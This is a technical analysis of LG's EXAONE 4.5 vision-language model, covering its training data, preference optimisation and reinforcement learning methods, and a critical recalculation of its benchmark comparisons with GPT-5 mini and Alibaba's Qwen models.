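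LG also added images of mathematics problems, charts, diagrams and documents to this collection. It says it did this to close the gap between general pretraining and what benchmarks require. This is common practice and can teach useful skills, but high scores on chart and diagram tests then partly reflect preparation for that kind of question. In describing the pretraining data, LG does not mention any check for overlap with the benchmark questions.

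For interleaved data, LG took web pages and kept their text and pictures in the original order. Unlike a caption, an article may discuss an image several paragraphs after it appears, and the model has to learn to connect the two. The *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* cites two public collections, MINT-1T and OmniCorpus, alongside LG's own material. A small classifier scored each page's text for educational quality and relevance to science and engineering, and LG repeated the highest-scoring pages more often in training. Because the classifier processes only text, it cannot by itself reject a well-written page for having irrelevant pictures.

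The text-recognition data cover single characters, words and whole documents in English and Korean. LG generated many of the images by printing text on varied backgrounds, and included pairs of words that look alike. An English example would be "modern" and "modem", which a model would confuse if it guessed from a word's general shape. For documents, the model had to convert charts, tables and pages into structured formats such as HTML, Markdown and JSON. Writing a table as HTML requires working out which row and column each cell belongs to, so this task teaches the model layout as well as reading.

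Grounding means tying words to places in an image. The model answers with a box [x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂], where the first two numbers mark the top-left corner and the last two the bottom-right. LG divides each horizontal coordinate by the image's width and each vertical one by its height, then multiplies by 1,000. In LG's example picture, which is 480 pixels wide and 1,000 high, a box from (120, 250) to (240, 500) becomes [250, 250, 500, 500]. The scaled numbers stay the same if the picture is resized, and the model can output them as ordinary text. LG took the convention from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Boxes are less precise in larger images because, with whole numbers, one step is about half a pixel across the width of this picture but four pixels in an image 4,000 pixels wide.

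Counting needed its own training data. The correct count is hard to establish in real photographs, where objects overlap or crowd together, so LG relied mainly on synthetic images. It also balanced the numbers and types of objects. Most ordinary pictures contain only a few of any one object, and a model trained on them can do well by guessing small numbers.

University-level diagrams and graphs are scarce in public datasets, so LG built a pipeline that searches for specialist documents, extracts information from them and uses it to generate problems with long written-out reasoning. LG started with a broad selection of material and later increased the share of specialised material in areas where the model was still weak. It does not say how it measured these weaknesses. If it used public benchmarks, it was in effect choosing training data to raise its scores on them.

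LG is more specific about its Korean material. It used pictures and descriptions of historical and present-day culture from the Korea Tourism Organization, and content on technology and games from the news sites IT Donga and Game Donga. LG also adapted its science pipeline to Korean and turned text problems into high-resolution images, so that the model had to read each question from an image before solving it.

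LG has not published the proportions of the data types, the size of any dataset or the number of distinct images. LG's example picture takes 612 tokens. At that rate, 645 billion image tokens would correspond to about a billion images, but many may be repeats. LG also has not named the models that wrote the synthetic captions and reasoning, and EXAONE 4.5 could have learned their mistakes. LG has published no ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient and measure the effect, so nobody outside LG can tell whether the Korean collection, the counting exercises or the science problems made a difference.

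### Whether the pretraining was "native"

In its blog post, LG AI Research describes native multimodal pretraining as training on text and images together "from the very beginning", in contrast to methods that train vision and language modules separately and then combine them. The technical report also uses the word "native", but it describes a procedure much closer to those methods. LG trained a language model on text, trained an encoder separately, then joined the two and continued training.

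The "From Scratch" label in LG's architecture diagram is not enough to support the claim. LG says it added text-only data to keep the model's language abilities from degrading, which makes sense only if the model already had them. LG also says the later extension to 256K tokens was stable because the base model could already handle 128K. Training from scratch on 8K sequences would not have produced such a model.

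Researchers who study native training use the term more strictly. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) applies it to models trained on multimodal data "from the ground up". In *More Than Seeing* (2026), it means training a single model from scratch on interleaved data, so that images and text share its capacity throughout and need no alignment afterwards. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) contrasts native training with the more common approach of connecting a pretrained language model to a separately pretrained encoder through a light projection layer. EXAONE 4.5 matches the more common approach.

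A model with a separate encoder can still be natively multimodal. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* compares designs with an encoder to designs that feed image patches straight into the main network, and counts both as native if all parts are trained from scratch. For the same compute, the two reached about the same loss, though the designs without an encoder needed fewer parameters. The problem with LG's claim is the order of training.

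*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) uses a better term for what LG did, "midtraining", which means continuing to train a text-only language model on multimodal data. LG's usage is partly defensible, since the training that introduced images covered more than a trillion tokens and updated all parameters, well before fine-tuning. But the phrase "from the very beginning" is wrong, because the language model had already been trained on 14 trillion tokens of text before any images were introduced.

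The label is a poor guide to quality, and the same paper gives some evidence for building an encoder for an existing language model. In its midtraining experiments, an encoder trained from scratch beat MetaCLIP, a ready-made contrastive encoder, mainly on text recognition, charts and questions that depend on visual detail. The proposed explanation is that the new encoder adapts to the language model from its first update, while contrastive features miss fine detail and the language model has to reshape them. LG's encoder falls between the two because it was new but had already been trained on captioning before it was connected to the language model. Captioning probably avoids some of the weakness of contrastive training, but the experiments did not test such an encoder.

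The midtrained models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, whose data mix was 70 per cent text, also stayed within a point of a text-only control on language tests. In LG's joint stages, text, including captions, made up only 44 per cent of the tokens, so the language model had less protection against forgetting. LG has not published a comparison with a version of the model that continued training on text alone.

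## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, EXAONE 4.5 could connect images with text but could not reliably answer requests. To improve this, LG post-trained it using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. LG names one reinforcement learning algorithm in its technical report and a different one in its blog post.

### Supervised fine-tuning

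In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers usually count only its errors on the answers, so it learns to respond to requests rather than write them.

According to the *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report*, LG prepared the training data separately for each domain. It trained the model on text-only requests and requests with images together, in all six supported languages. According to its blog post, LG AI Research also built datasets of industrial documents with complex tables, formulas and multi-column pages. The training ran in several stages with different data. LG has not published the number of stages, the number of examples or each language's share.

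The examples covered both the reasoning and the non-reasoning mode. When LG AI Research trained EXAONE 4.0 on too much reasoning data, the model tended to reason at length even with reasoning mode switched off. LG settled on 1.5 reasoning tokens for each non-reasoning token. Reasoning answers are long, so they can be a small minority of the examples at that ratio. If they were ten times as long as the others, they would make up about 13% of the examples.

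LG has not given the ratio for EXAONE 4.5. The new model reasons unless the user turns reasoning off, according to its model card, whereas users of EXAONE 4.0 had to turn it on. Reasoning raised the older model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 35.9 to 85.3. The model card lists EXAONE 4.5's scores only in reasoning mode, so the quality of its answers without reasoning is harder to judge.

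Problems with reliably correct answers are scarce in mathematics and programming. While preparing EXAONE 4.0, LG AI Research found that training on several different answers to one problem helped as much as adding new problems. For K-EXAONE, LG used language models to generate software tools, tasks that use them, and tests of whether each task was completed, then discarded unrealistic or impossible tasks, leaving hundreds that were usable. LG may have reused both methods for EXAONE 4.5, but the technical report doesn't include that detail.

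### Extending the context to 256K tokens

LG doubled the context length from 128K (131,072) tokens in EXAONE 4.0 to 256K in EXAONE 4.5. The new tokenizer also fits about 30 per cent more text into each token, so the context holds about 2.6 times as much text as before.

LG had extended the context windows of its earlier models in a separate phase between pretraining and fine-tuning. It extended EXAONE 4.0's from 4K to 32K and then to 128K tokens, and K-EXAONE's from 8K to 32K and then to 256K. At each step, LG ran a "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a fact in a long text and asks the model to find it, and kept training until the model almost always succeeded. For K-EXAONE, LG also mixed in short texts so that the model would not get worse at them.

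For EXAONE 4.5, LG dropped the separate phase for longer sequences and included them in supervised fine-tuning. The model could then learn from the same examples both to follow instructions and to find relevant material in long inputs. LG used context parallelism, which splits each long sequence across several processors.

LG argues that this was safe because the language model could already handle 128K tokens and the vision encoder already worked well with it. The architecture probably helped too. EXAONE 4.5 applies rotary position embedding only within its 4,096-token sliding windows, so doubling the context introduced no unfamiliar rotations. But the global layers still had to pick out relevant tokens from twice as many.

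A weakness of this argument is that the model may have lost some of its ability with long inputs before fine-tuning began, because LG had just trained it on 1.155 trillion tokens in sequences of at most 8K. LG reports that the extension was stable and preserved the model's reasoning, but it has not published needle-in-a-haystack results for EXAONE 4.5 or a comparison with a separate extension phase. On LG's one test of long documents, EXAONE 4.5 scores slightly below K-EXAONE, which had such a phase, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to it.

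### Learning from better and worse answers

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model only good answers to imitate, while preference optimisation also gives it bad ones to avoid. LG did preference optimisation offline, training on a fixed collection of answers instead of having the model write new ones during training. It ran some rounds before reinforcement learning and others at the end, to improve safety and skills such as text recognition, chart reading, dialogue and instruction following.

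For vision tasks LG used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has a request x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For a question about a chart, y⁺ might give the correct value and y⁻ the value of the neighbouring bar. Training minimises the average of

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

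LG set β to 0.1. At the start the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 148 times as likely and the rejected one 148 times less likely. The bracket is then 10, which β reduces to 1, and σ rises to 0.73. The gradient scales with 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so the model is still learning from this pair. With β at 1, σ would be almost 1 and the gradient almost 0. A small β thus lets the model move quite far from the reference. In an answer of 100 tokens, a factor of 148 amounts to only about 5 per cent per token.

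LG chose DPO for vision because the reference model keeps training stable. For text it used GROUPER, a method it had developed for K-EXAONE, because many of its text examples had several rejected answers and DPO compares only two at a time. GROUPER takes a group of G answers to the same request, four in LG's case, and minimises the average of

L = −(1/G) Σ Aᵢ · exp( (1/|yᵢ|) log π(yᵢ|x) ).

The exponential is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Because this is an average per token, a long answer doesn't count as unlikely merely for being long. The weight Aᵢ is positive for answers the model should make more likely and negative for those it should make less likely.

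To get the weights, LG starts from a reward r for each answer. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives z, and then stretches the result to run from −1 to 1:

Aᵢ = 2 (zᵢ − min z) / (max z − min z) − 1.

For rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.36.

| Reward | z | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
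| 0.4 | −0.28 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −1.39 | −1 |

The stretch cancels the standardising step, so applying the second formula directly to the rewards gives the same weights. The stretch also hides how far apart the rewards were. Rewards of 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85 produce the same weights as in the table, so the model learns to avoid the worst of four good answers as strongly as it would avoid a useless one. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on how LG selects its groups, which it has not described.

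LG AI Research's introduction to K-EXAONE, *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology*, describes two kinds of scoring behind the model's rewards. Fixed rules check, for example, whether an answer is safe and follows the instructions, and rubrics score qualities such as creativity, logic and naturalness. The company says that comparing answers in groups evens out errors in individual scores.

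Unlike DPO, GROUPER needs no reference model. This saves the memory and computation of running a second copy, but leaves nothing to hold the model near its starting point. The exponential gives some protection because it makes the push on each answer proportional to the answer's average token probability, so the push away from a bad answer weakens as that answer becomes unlikely.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

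In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and the developer rewards the good ones. LG trained the model on text and visual problems together. The text problems covered mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following, and the visual ones included charts, documents and questions about several images at once.

LG used K-EXAONE's reward system for text, which combines fixed rules with a language model acting as judge. In EXAONE 4.0, for example, a program earned a reward only if it passed every test, and LG used the judge to recheck science answers that the rules had marked wrong. The visual tasks had their own reward functions, which LG has not described. In the model card, LG recommends asking for final answers inside "\boxed{}", a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, because the model tends to use that format and software can find the answer more easily.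 This tendency may come from the training, since a rule-based checker also has to find the final answer.

According to the technical report, LG updated the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training software compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference is the answer's advantage:

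Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model answers a problem four times and is right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the right answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0. LG removed such groups because the model cannot learn from them which answers to prefer.

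This filter discards many attempts at hard problems. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, all four answers in a group of four will be wrong with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. With 16 answers, the probability drops to 19 per cent, but generating them takes four times as much compute. LG has not published the group size it used.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, but LG left this step out to keep training stable. The division would turn the advantages in the example into 1.73 and −0.58. It would produce the same advantages from rewards of 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, even though those answers are almost equally good. Without it, the best of those answers gets an advantage of only 0.015. This matters most for tasks with partial credit, which would be a natural choice for scoring document transcription. LG kept the same kind of stretching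 of small differences in GROUPER.

LG combined GRPO with IcePop, a technique from the Ling Team at the Chinese company Ant Group. IcePop deals with a mismatch between the program that generates answers, which is built for speed, and the one that computes updates. The two programs do arithmetic slightly differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Over long answers, these differences can destabilise training.

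IcePop divides the training program's probability for each token by the generating program's, and excludes the token from the update if the ratio falls outside a set range. For K-EXAONE, LG had used a milder correction that capped high ratios but kept the tokens. For example, with a cap of 2 and an IcePop range of 0.5 to 2, a token with a ratio of 3 would have a weight of 2 under the cap, and a token with a ratio of 0.1 would have a weight of 0.1. IcePop would exclude both. LG has not said what range it chose. The two programs' probabilities tend to differ more in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny difference can send a token to another expert, so a dense model like EXAONE 4.5 probably needed IcePop less than K-EXAONE would have.

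### AGAPO and the disagreement between LG's documents

In its blog post on EXAONE 4.5, LG AI Research credits the model's reasoning to AGAPO, an algorithm it developed in-house, and criticises conventional methods for discarding groups of answers that are all wrong. It says AGAPO learns from those groups by penalising the faulty reasoning. In the technical report, however, LG describes discarding such groups and does not mention AGAPO.

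LG AI Research introduced AGAPO (Asymmetric Sampling and Global Advantage Policy Optimization), a modified version of GRPO, in its report on EXAONE 4.0. GRPO normally clips its updates, so a token stops contributing once its probability has changed by more than, say, 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 50 per cent can then rise to 60 per cent, but one at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent. LG removed the clipping because rare tokens often mark the points where reasoning changes direction. AGAPO keeps GRPO's penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but calculates it over each whole answer.

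The "asymmetric sampling" in the name means leaving out problems that the model always solves but keeping those it always fails. LG wrote that the all-wrong groups would get a small negative reward through the calculation of the advantages. This calculation has two steps. AGAPO first compares each answer with the average of the others in its group,

A_loo,i = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ,

and then standardises the results over all the groups in the batch:

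A_global,i = (A_loo,i − mean(A_loo)) / std(A_loo).

When one of four answers is right, the first step gives the right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1/3. When all four are wrong, each gets 0. Subtracting the batch mean in the second step doesn't change these values, because the advantages in every group add up to zero. In a group of G answers, each reward is added in full to its own answer's advantage, and 1/(G − 1) of it is subtracted from each of the other G − 1. The batch mean is therefore zero.

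So under LG's published formula, an all-wrong group gets no penalty for being wrong and affects training only indirectly. In a batch of the two groups above, the mixed group's advantages are 2.45 and −0.82, compared with 1.73 and −0.58 without the all-wrong group, because the extra zeros lower the standard deviation. The drift penalty also applies to the all-wrong group, but it pulls the model back toward its starting point whether the answers are right or wrong. Subtracting the batch's mean reward from the raw rewards would have had the effect LG describes, giving each answer in the all-wrong group −0.125. LG's code may do something like this that the formula leaves out.

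The inconsistency predates EXAONE 4.5. When LG AI Research introduced K-EXAONE, it also wrote that AGAPO learns from groups in which every answer is wrong. But in the K-EXAONE technical report, it named AGAPO as the algorithm and stated that it dropped every group with identical rewards, since their advantages are zero. LG AI Research also removed the drift penalty.

| LG's account | Algorithm | All-wrong groups | Scaling over the batch |
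|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0, technical report | AGAPO | Kept | Yes |
| K-EXAONE, technical report | AGAPO | Dropped | Yes |
| K-EXAONE, introduction | AGAPO | Kept | Not mentioned |
| EXAONE 4.5, technical report | GRPO with IcePop | Dropped | Not mentioned |
| EXAONE 4.5, blog post | AGAPO | Kept | Yes |

The technical report is probably right about EXAONE 4.5. It gives specific settings and cites the work they come from, while the blog post's account closely follows LG's 2025 description of AGAPO. The blog post also omits preference optimisation, and its section on vision tests mistakenly says that a Qwen model outperformed itself. LG may use "AGAPO" loosely for the current version of its method, as the changes in K-EXAONE suggest, but that would not explain why its own researchers called the method GRPO.

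LG had not corrected the blog post by August 2026. The model card at that time referred readers to both documents without naming an algorithm. No open thread on the model's Hugging Face discussion page mentioned the disagreement in its title.

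## The visual test results and the comparison with GPT-5 mini

LG tested EXAONE 4.5 on 19 visual benchmarks and compared it with four other models. EXAONE beats GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, on 16 of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, beats EXAONE on all 19, but LG's press release does not mention it. The other two baselines are also from Alibaba: Qwen3-VL-32B, a dense model the same size as EXAONE, and Qwen3-VL-235B, a mixture-of-experts model about seven times as large.

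### How LG ran the tests

LG compares EXAONE's scores in reasoning mode with the other models' scores in their reasoning modes. The amount of reasoning makes a big difference. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) shows that GPT-5 mini scored 67.3 on the MMMU-Pro benchmark with the most reasoning and 53.7 with the least, and 79.1 and 59.6 on MathVista. LG used the higher figures.

According to the *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report*, the model could write up to 32K tokens per answer. LG set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 1.0 for most tests and 0.6 for the document and Korean tests. A token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the score the model gives it and T is the temperature. A token that scores one point higher than another is therefore 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1.0 and 5.3 times as likely at 0.6. The software chose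 only among the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability.

LG also applied a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared in the answer. This helps stop a model from repeating itself endlessly, but it could do some harm in transcription, because a correct copy of a table repeats the same digits and tags many times. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends the same penalty for general use of Qwen3.5-27B, so the penalty is unlikely to explain why EXAONE trails that model on documents.

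LG's model card recommends nearly the same settings, so users can reproduce them. LG does not say how many times it ran each test, which matters because at a temperature of 1.0, a second run would give somewhat different answers and a slightly different score.

LG's rule for the baseline models was to use scores from their developers' documents where it could find them, and otherwise to run the models itself with the recommended settings. The tables in the technical report and the model card do not mark which scores LG measured itself, though The Investor reported that LG labelled some of its published figures as self-measured.

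### What the benchmarks ask

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) collected 11,500 university-level questions with pictures, in 30 subjects. A later team found that language models could answer some of them without the pictures. One question asked for the labels on a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, got it right because only one of the four options listed the stages in the textbook order.

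*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore removed the questions that at least three of four text-only models usually got right. It also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten and added a second copy of each question as a screenshot or photograph containing all the text. This left 1,730 questions, each in two formats, and a model's score is its average over both. A question might show a circuit diagram and ask for the voltage across one component, with ten values to choose from.

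The researchers estimated human experts' scores on MMMU-Pro from their results on the original questions. The estimates are 73.0 for the weakest group, 80.8 for the middle one and 85.4 for the best. EXAONE scored 68.6, which is below all three, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 75.0, which is above only the weakest group's estimate.

MathVision consists of problems from mathematics competitions. *Re-ranking Reasoning Context with Tree Search Makes Large Vision-Language Models Stronger* (2025) reports that it has 3,040 questions in 16 subjects and five levels of difficulty. Qwen's model card has an example that, judging by its file name, comes from this benchmark. Four circles are centred on the corners of a square. The two big circles touch each other and both small ones. The task is to find how many times larger the big radius R is than the small radius r.

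The big circles must be at opposite corners. If the square has side s, its diagonal gives 2R = s√2 and its side gives R + r = s. Dividing one radius by the other gives

R/r = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

The wrong options include 2.5 and √5, which is about 2.24, so an estimate from the picture is not enough.

Two more mathematics tests count towards LG's headline figure. *MathVista* (2023) mixes charts, geometry, word problems, textbook science and questions about ordinary pictures. LG used its 1,000-question "mini" version. WeMath breaks problems into smaller steps to show where a model goes wrong. *H-OPD* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, used 1,740 WeMath questions.

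CharXiv uses charts from scientific papers. LG reports results only for the reasoning questions, which require several steps. A typical one might ask which of two plotted methods improves more between two points on the horizontal axis. LG's model card has a similar example, not from CharXiv, that asks how much larger a model from winter 2025 is than one from summer 2024. EXAONE 4.5 has to find both sizes in the user's image before it can compare them.

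In OmniDocBench, the model converts a page into structured text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports the result as a normalised edit distance, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or change, divided by the length of the text. If a financial statement contains the line "Net profit 1,280" and the model writes "1,230", that is one error in 16 characters, or about 0.06 for the line. On a page of 3,000 characters, the same error adds only about 0.0003, so a good score does not guarantee that the numbers an accountant needs are right. LG reports its OmniDocBench results on a different scale, where 100 is the best score.

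### The scores

| Benchmark | EXAONE 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **STEM and puzzles** | | | | | |
| MMMU | 78.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 78.1 | 80.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | 68.6 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| MathVision | 75.2 | 71.9 | 86.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |
| MathVista (mini) | 85.0 | 79.1 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 85.8 |
| WeMath | 79.1 | 70.3 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 74.8 |
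| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 42.1 | 34.4 | 62.4 | 41.6 | 47.6 |
| LogicVista (logic) | 73.8 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 70.9 | 72.2 |
| BabyVision (basic visual reasoning) | 18.8 | 20.9 | 44.6 | 17.4 | 22.2 |
| **Documents** | | | | | |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 89.0 | 88.2 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| ChartQAPro (charts) | 62.2 | 60.9 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | 71.7 | 68.6 | 79.5 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| OCRBench v2 (text recognition) | 63.2 | 55.8 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
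| OmniDocBench v1.5 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| **General** | | | | | |
| MMStar | 74.9 | 74.1 | 81.0 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| BLINK | 68.8 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| HallusionBench | 63.7 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| **Korean** | | | | | |
| KMMMU | 42.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.8 | 42.1 |
| K-Viscuit | 80.1 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| KRETA | 91.9 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 90.3 | 92.8 |

The technical report and the model card agree on every figure here, but the English version of LG's blog post wrongly says that Qwen3-VL-32B beat both GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 68.1, below the 68.4 that Qwen reports for Sonnet. LG must have meant EXAONE, which scored 68.6 and did beat both models.

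The table uses the higher of Qwen3.5-27B's two BabyVision scores, 44.6, which LG copied from a test where the model could run code. Without code, it scored 34.8, which is still far above EXAONE's 18.8.

### Rebuilding the headline figure

The press release gives EXAONE an average of 77.3 on five STEM benchmarks without naming them. Averaging its scores on MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVision, MathVista and WeMath in LG's table gives the same figure.

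(78.7 + 68.6 + 75.2 + 85.0 + 79.1) / 5 = 77.3

The same calculation gives 73.5 for GPT-5 mini and 77.0 for Qwen3-VL-235B, again matching the press release. It gives 83.0 for Qwen3.5-27B. LG's own table included all the numbers for this comparison. News coverage such as the Asia Business Daily's *Simultaneous Reasoning with Text and Images"... LG Unveils Multimodal AI 'Exaone 4.5'* repeated the company's averages without mentioning Qwen3.5-27B, the stronger and smaller model.

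| Average of | EXAONE 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five STEM tests (headline) | 77.3 | 73.5 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| All eight STEM and puzzle tests | 65.2 | 61.7 | 74.9 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| Five document tests | 73.5 | 70.1 | 79.1 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Three general tests | 69.1 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| The 13 tests in the press release | 73.9 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
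| Three Korean tests | 71.6 | 72.0 | 77.4 | 68.9 | 72.9 |

LG's table lists eight tests under "STEM / Puzzle", and Qwen3-VL-235B leads EXAONE by 65.9 to 65.2 when all eight are averaged. Leaving three out is defensible, because LogicVista and BabyVision are closer to puzzles than to science and MedXpertQA is about medicine. Including LogicVista would even have helped EXAONE. But EXAONE's lead over Qwen3-VL-235B on the remaining five depends on the selection, since adding MedXpertQA alone would reverse it.

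There are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight. EXAONE has a higher average than Alibaba's larger Qwen3-VL-235B in 11 of them, ties in one and trails in 44. It leads OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in all 56. LG's choice of tests therefore matters a lot for the claim about Qwen3-VL-235B but hardly at all for the claim about GPT-5 mini.

### The claims about 13 tests, documents and Korean

LG states in the heading of its press release that EXAONE surpasses GPT-5 mini and "Qwen-3-VL" across 13 visual benchmarks. These are the five headline tests, the five document tests and the three general tests. EXAONE beats GPT-5 mini on 12 of the 13, and its average score is 2.9 points higher.

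Whether LG's claim about Qwen3-VL is true depends on which model it means. EXAONE's average of 73.9 is just above the 32-billion-parameter version's 73.6 and just below the 235-billion-parameter version's 74.3. The press release compares EXAONE with the larger model on the STEM average but does not specify a size for the 13 tests. It also says EXAONE "consistently" surpassed its rivals' averages in these categories, but both versions of Qwen3-VL have a higher average on the three general tests.

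In the model card, LG AI Research claims that EXAONE outperforms the best models of similar size in document understanding and Korean. On documents, it is almost level with Qwen3-VL-32B, at 73.5 to 73.4. EXAONE reasons better about charts, leading by 6.5 points on CharXiv and slightly on ChartQAPro and AI2D, but it is worse at transcribing text, trailing by 5.2 points on OCRBench v2 and 1.9 on OmniDocBench.

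This pattern gives little support to LG's argument that a large vision encoder would preserve detail. Text recognition depends heavily on detail, and a competing model of the same total size does it better. The scores do not refute the argument either, because the two models also differ in their training. EXAONE comes fourth of the five models on OmniDocBench, the document test closest to the scanned documents and financial statements that LG advertises.

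The claim is false for Qwen3.5-27B, which is smaller than EXAONE and leads it by 5.6 points on documents and 5.8 on Korean. LG's press release also describes EXAONE's 62.2 on ChartQAPro as the highest among models in its class, but LG's table lists Qwen3.5-27B at 66.8.

Of the three Korean tests, KMMMU is a Korean counterpart to MMMU, K-Viscuit tests knowledge of Korean culture, and KRETA covers reading and reasoning about Korean text in images. EXAONE beats Qwen3-VL-32B on all three, by an average of 2.7 points, which is the best evidence that LG's work on Korean data helped. GPT-5 mini averages 72.0 to EXAONE's 71.6. It scores slightly lower than EXAONE on KMMMU and K-Viscuit but 2.9 points higher on KRETA.

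### Which gaps are larger than chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked, so a small difference between two models may be luck. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

LG's technical report highlights EXAONE's lead over GPT-5 mini on MMMU-Pro, 68.6 to 67.3. With 3,460 questions, the standard error is about 0.8 points for each model. For the difference between two independent scores, the squared errors add up:

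√(0.79² + 0.80²) ≈ 1.1 points.

The gap of 1.3 points is barely larger than this. Its 95 per cent interval is about −0.9 to 3.5 points, so GPT-5 mini could be slightly better.

This standard error could be too low or too high. The 3,460 questions are 1,730 questions asked in two versions, and a model that gets one version right will often get the other right too. If the second version added no information, the standard error would rise to 1.6 points. But both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard, which makes the estimated difference between them more precise than the formula implies. Results for each question would show which effect is larger, but LG has not published them.

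The same formula shows which tests contribute most to the STEM average. It requires the number of questions used, which LG does not state, so the figures below assume 900 questions for MMMU, the size of its usual validation set, and the full MathVision benchmark.

| Test | Questions | EXAONE's lead over GPT-5 mini | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 900 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 3,460 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
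| MathVision | 3,040 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| MathVista (mini) | 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| WeMath | 1,740 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| Average of the five | | 3.8 | 0.7 |

A lead of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. By this standard, EXAONE does better than GPT-5 mini on the three mathematics tests, and the two models are about even on the university-level questions in MMMU and MMMU-Pro. WeMath alone accounts for nearly half of EXAONE's lead in the average score.

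EXAONE leads Qwen3-VL-235B by 0.3 points on the STEM average, but the standard error of that lead is about 0.65, so the two are effectively tied. That is still a good result for a model with a seventh of the parameters, although EXAONE does more computation per token because Qwen3-VL-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

### Where GPT-5 mini's scores come from

Sampling error doesn't include differences in how the models were tested, and LG did not run all the tests itself. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B lists GPT-5 mini's scores on 11 of LG's 19 benchmarks, and all 11 match LG's figures exactly. LG seems to have taken those scores from the model card.

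For three of the tests, this departs from LG's own rule, because OpenAI had published scores for them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists GPT-5 mini at 81.6 on MMMU, 74.1 on MMMU-Pro and 75.5 on CharXiv. LG lists it at 79.0, 67.3 and 68.6. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 mini beats EXAONE on all three.

Most of the difference probably comes from tools. OpenAI let the model run Python code for CharXiv. It did not mention Python beside the MMMU-Pro score at the time, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4 mini and nano* later listed GPT-5 mini at 74.1 with Python and 67.5 without. LG does not mention giving EXAONE any tools in the visual tests, so 67.5 is the fairer comparison, and it is close to the 67.3 that LG used. The MMMU score is harder to explain because OpenAI has not said whether the model used Python there.

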